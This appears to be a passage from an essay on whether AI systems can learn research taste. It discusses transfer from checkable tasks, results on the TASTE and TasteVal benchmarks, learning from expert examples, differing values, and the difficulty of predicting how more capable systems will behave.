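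TASTE leaves open whether taste learned on problems with clear scores will extend to problems without them. It argues that training towards one hard-to-verify benchmark probably does not easily improve performance on others, because models would likely be much stronger by now if it did. It predicts that a large collection of such benchmarks would improve transfer. Developers could then compare training methods and choose those that also raise scores on held-out benchmarks. The paper describes this as partly a risk, since it would help make AI more capable in general as well as better at safety research.

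The experiments so far suggest that some skill carries over, but unevenly:

- Mule and colleagues' small models lost their lead over GPT-5 outside the field they had trained on.
- In Canavan and colleagues' tests, learning to compare numbers helped the larger Llama model spot malicious commands more than it helped the smaller one, so transfer may improve with size.
- Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts on four TasteVal tasks with a visible score, but did no better than chance on TASTE.

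The contrast between TasteVal and TASTE fits the doubtful view best, but TASTE's answers are expert opinions, and those experts had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Models' scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily since late 2024, as Amodei's view would predict. But developers used both human feedback and checkable tasks in that period, so the rise doesn't show which kind of training caused it.

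A cleaner experiment would train a model only on checkable tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as the recently solved research problems that Bowkis and colleagues suggest using as tests. But success on solved problems might not extend to questions that nobody can ever settle.

### What more examples could teach

Polanyi's own examples are a reason to expect that AI systems can learn much of what experts leave unsaid. Students learn to recognise diseases and rocks through practice, even though their teachers can't describe everything to look for. Neural networks learned to recognise objects in much the same way, from ImageNet's labelled pictures, and Gong and colleagues' models learned journals' preferences from published articles.

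Learning from examples works best when the examples are reliable. A medical student can study X-rays from patients whose diagnosis a later test confirmed. Good examples of research taste are scarcer, because each may take months or years to produce and researchers seldom publish their failures. A laboratory could help by recording every idea it considers, why it rejected most of them, and what happened when someone later tried one. A model would probably learn more about taste from such a record than from published papers.

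More examples won't settle disagreements about values. Suppose one of the foundation's directors always prefers to help 10,000 families now, and another always prefers to develop a device that might help millions later. With enough of their past decisions, a model could learn to predict both directors perfectly, but somebody would still have to decide which of them it should follow. Training on both directors' decisions together would produce a compromise in which the weight of each director's values depended on how many decisions that director had happened to make.

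Unobserved outcomes cause a different problem. In grant-making, a lottery between similar projects can partly make up for the missing examples. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can safely try out the release of a superintelligent system, so a lottery can't help there. However many examples developers collect from weaker systems, someone has to judge whether a much more capable one will behave the same way.
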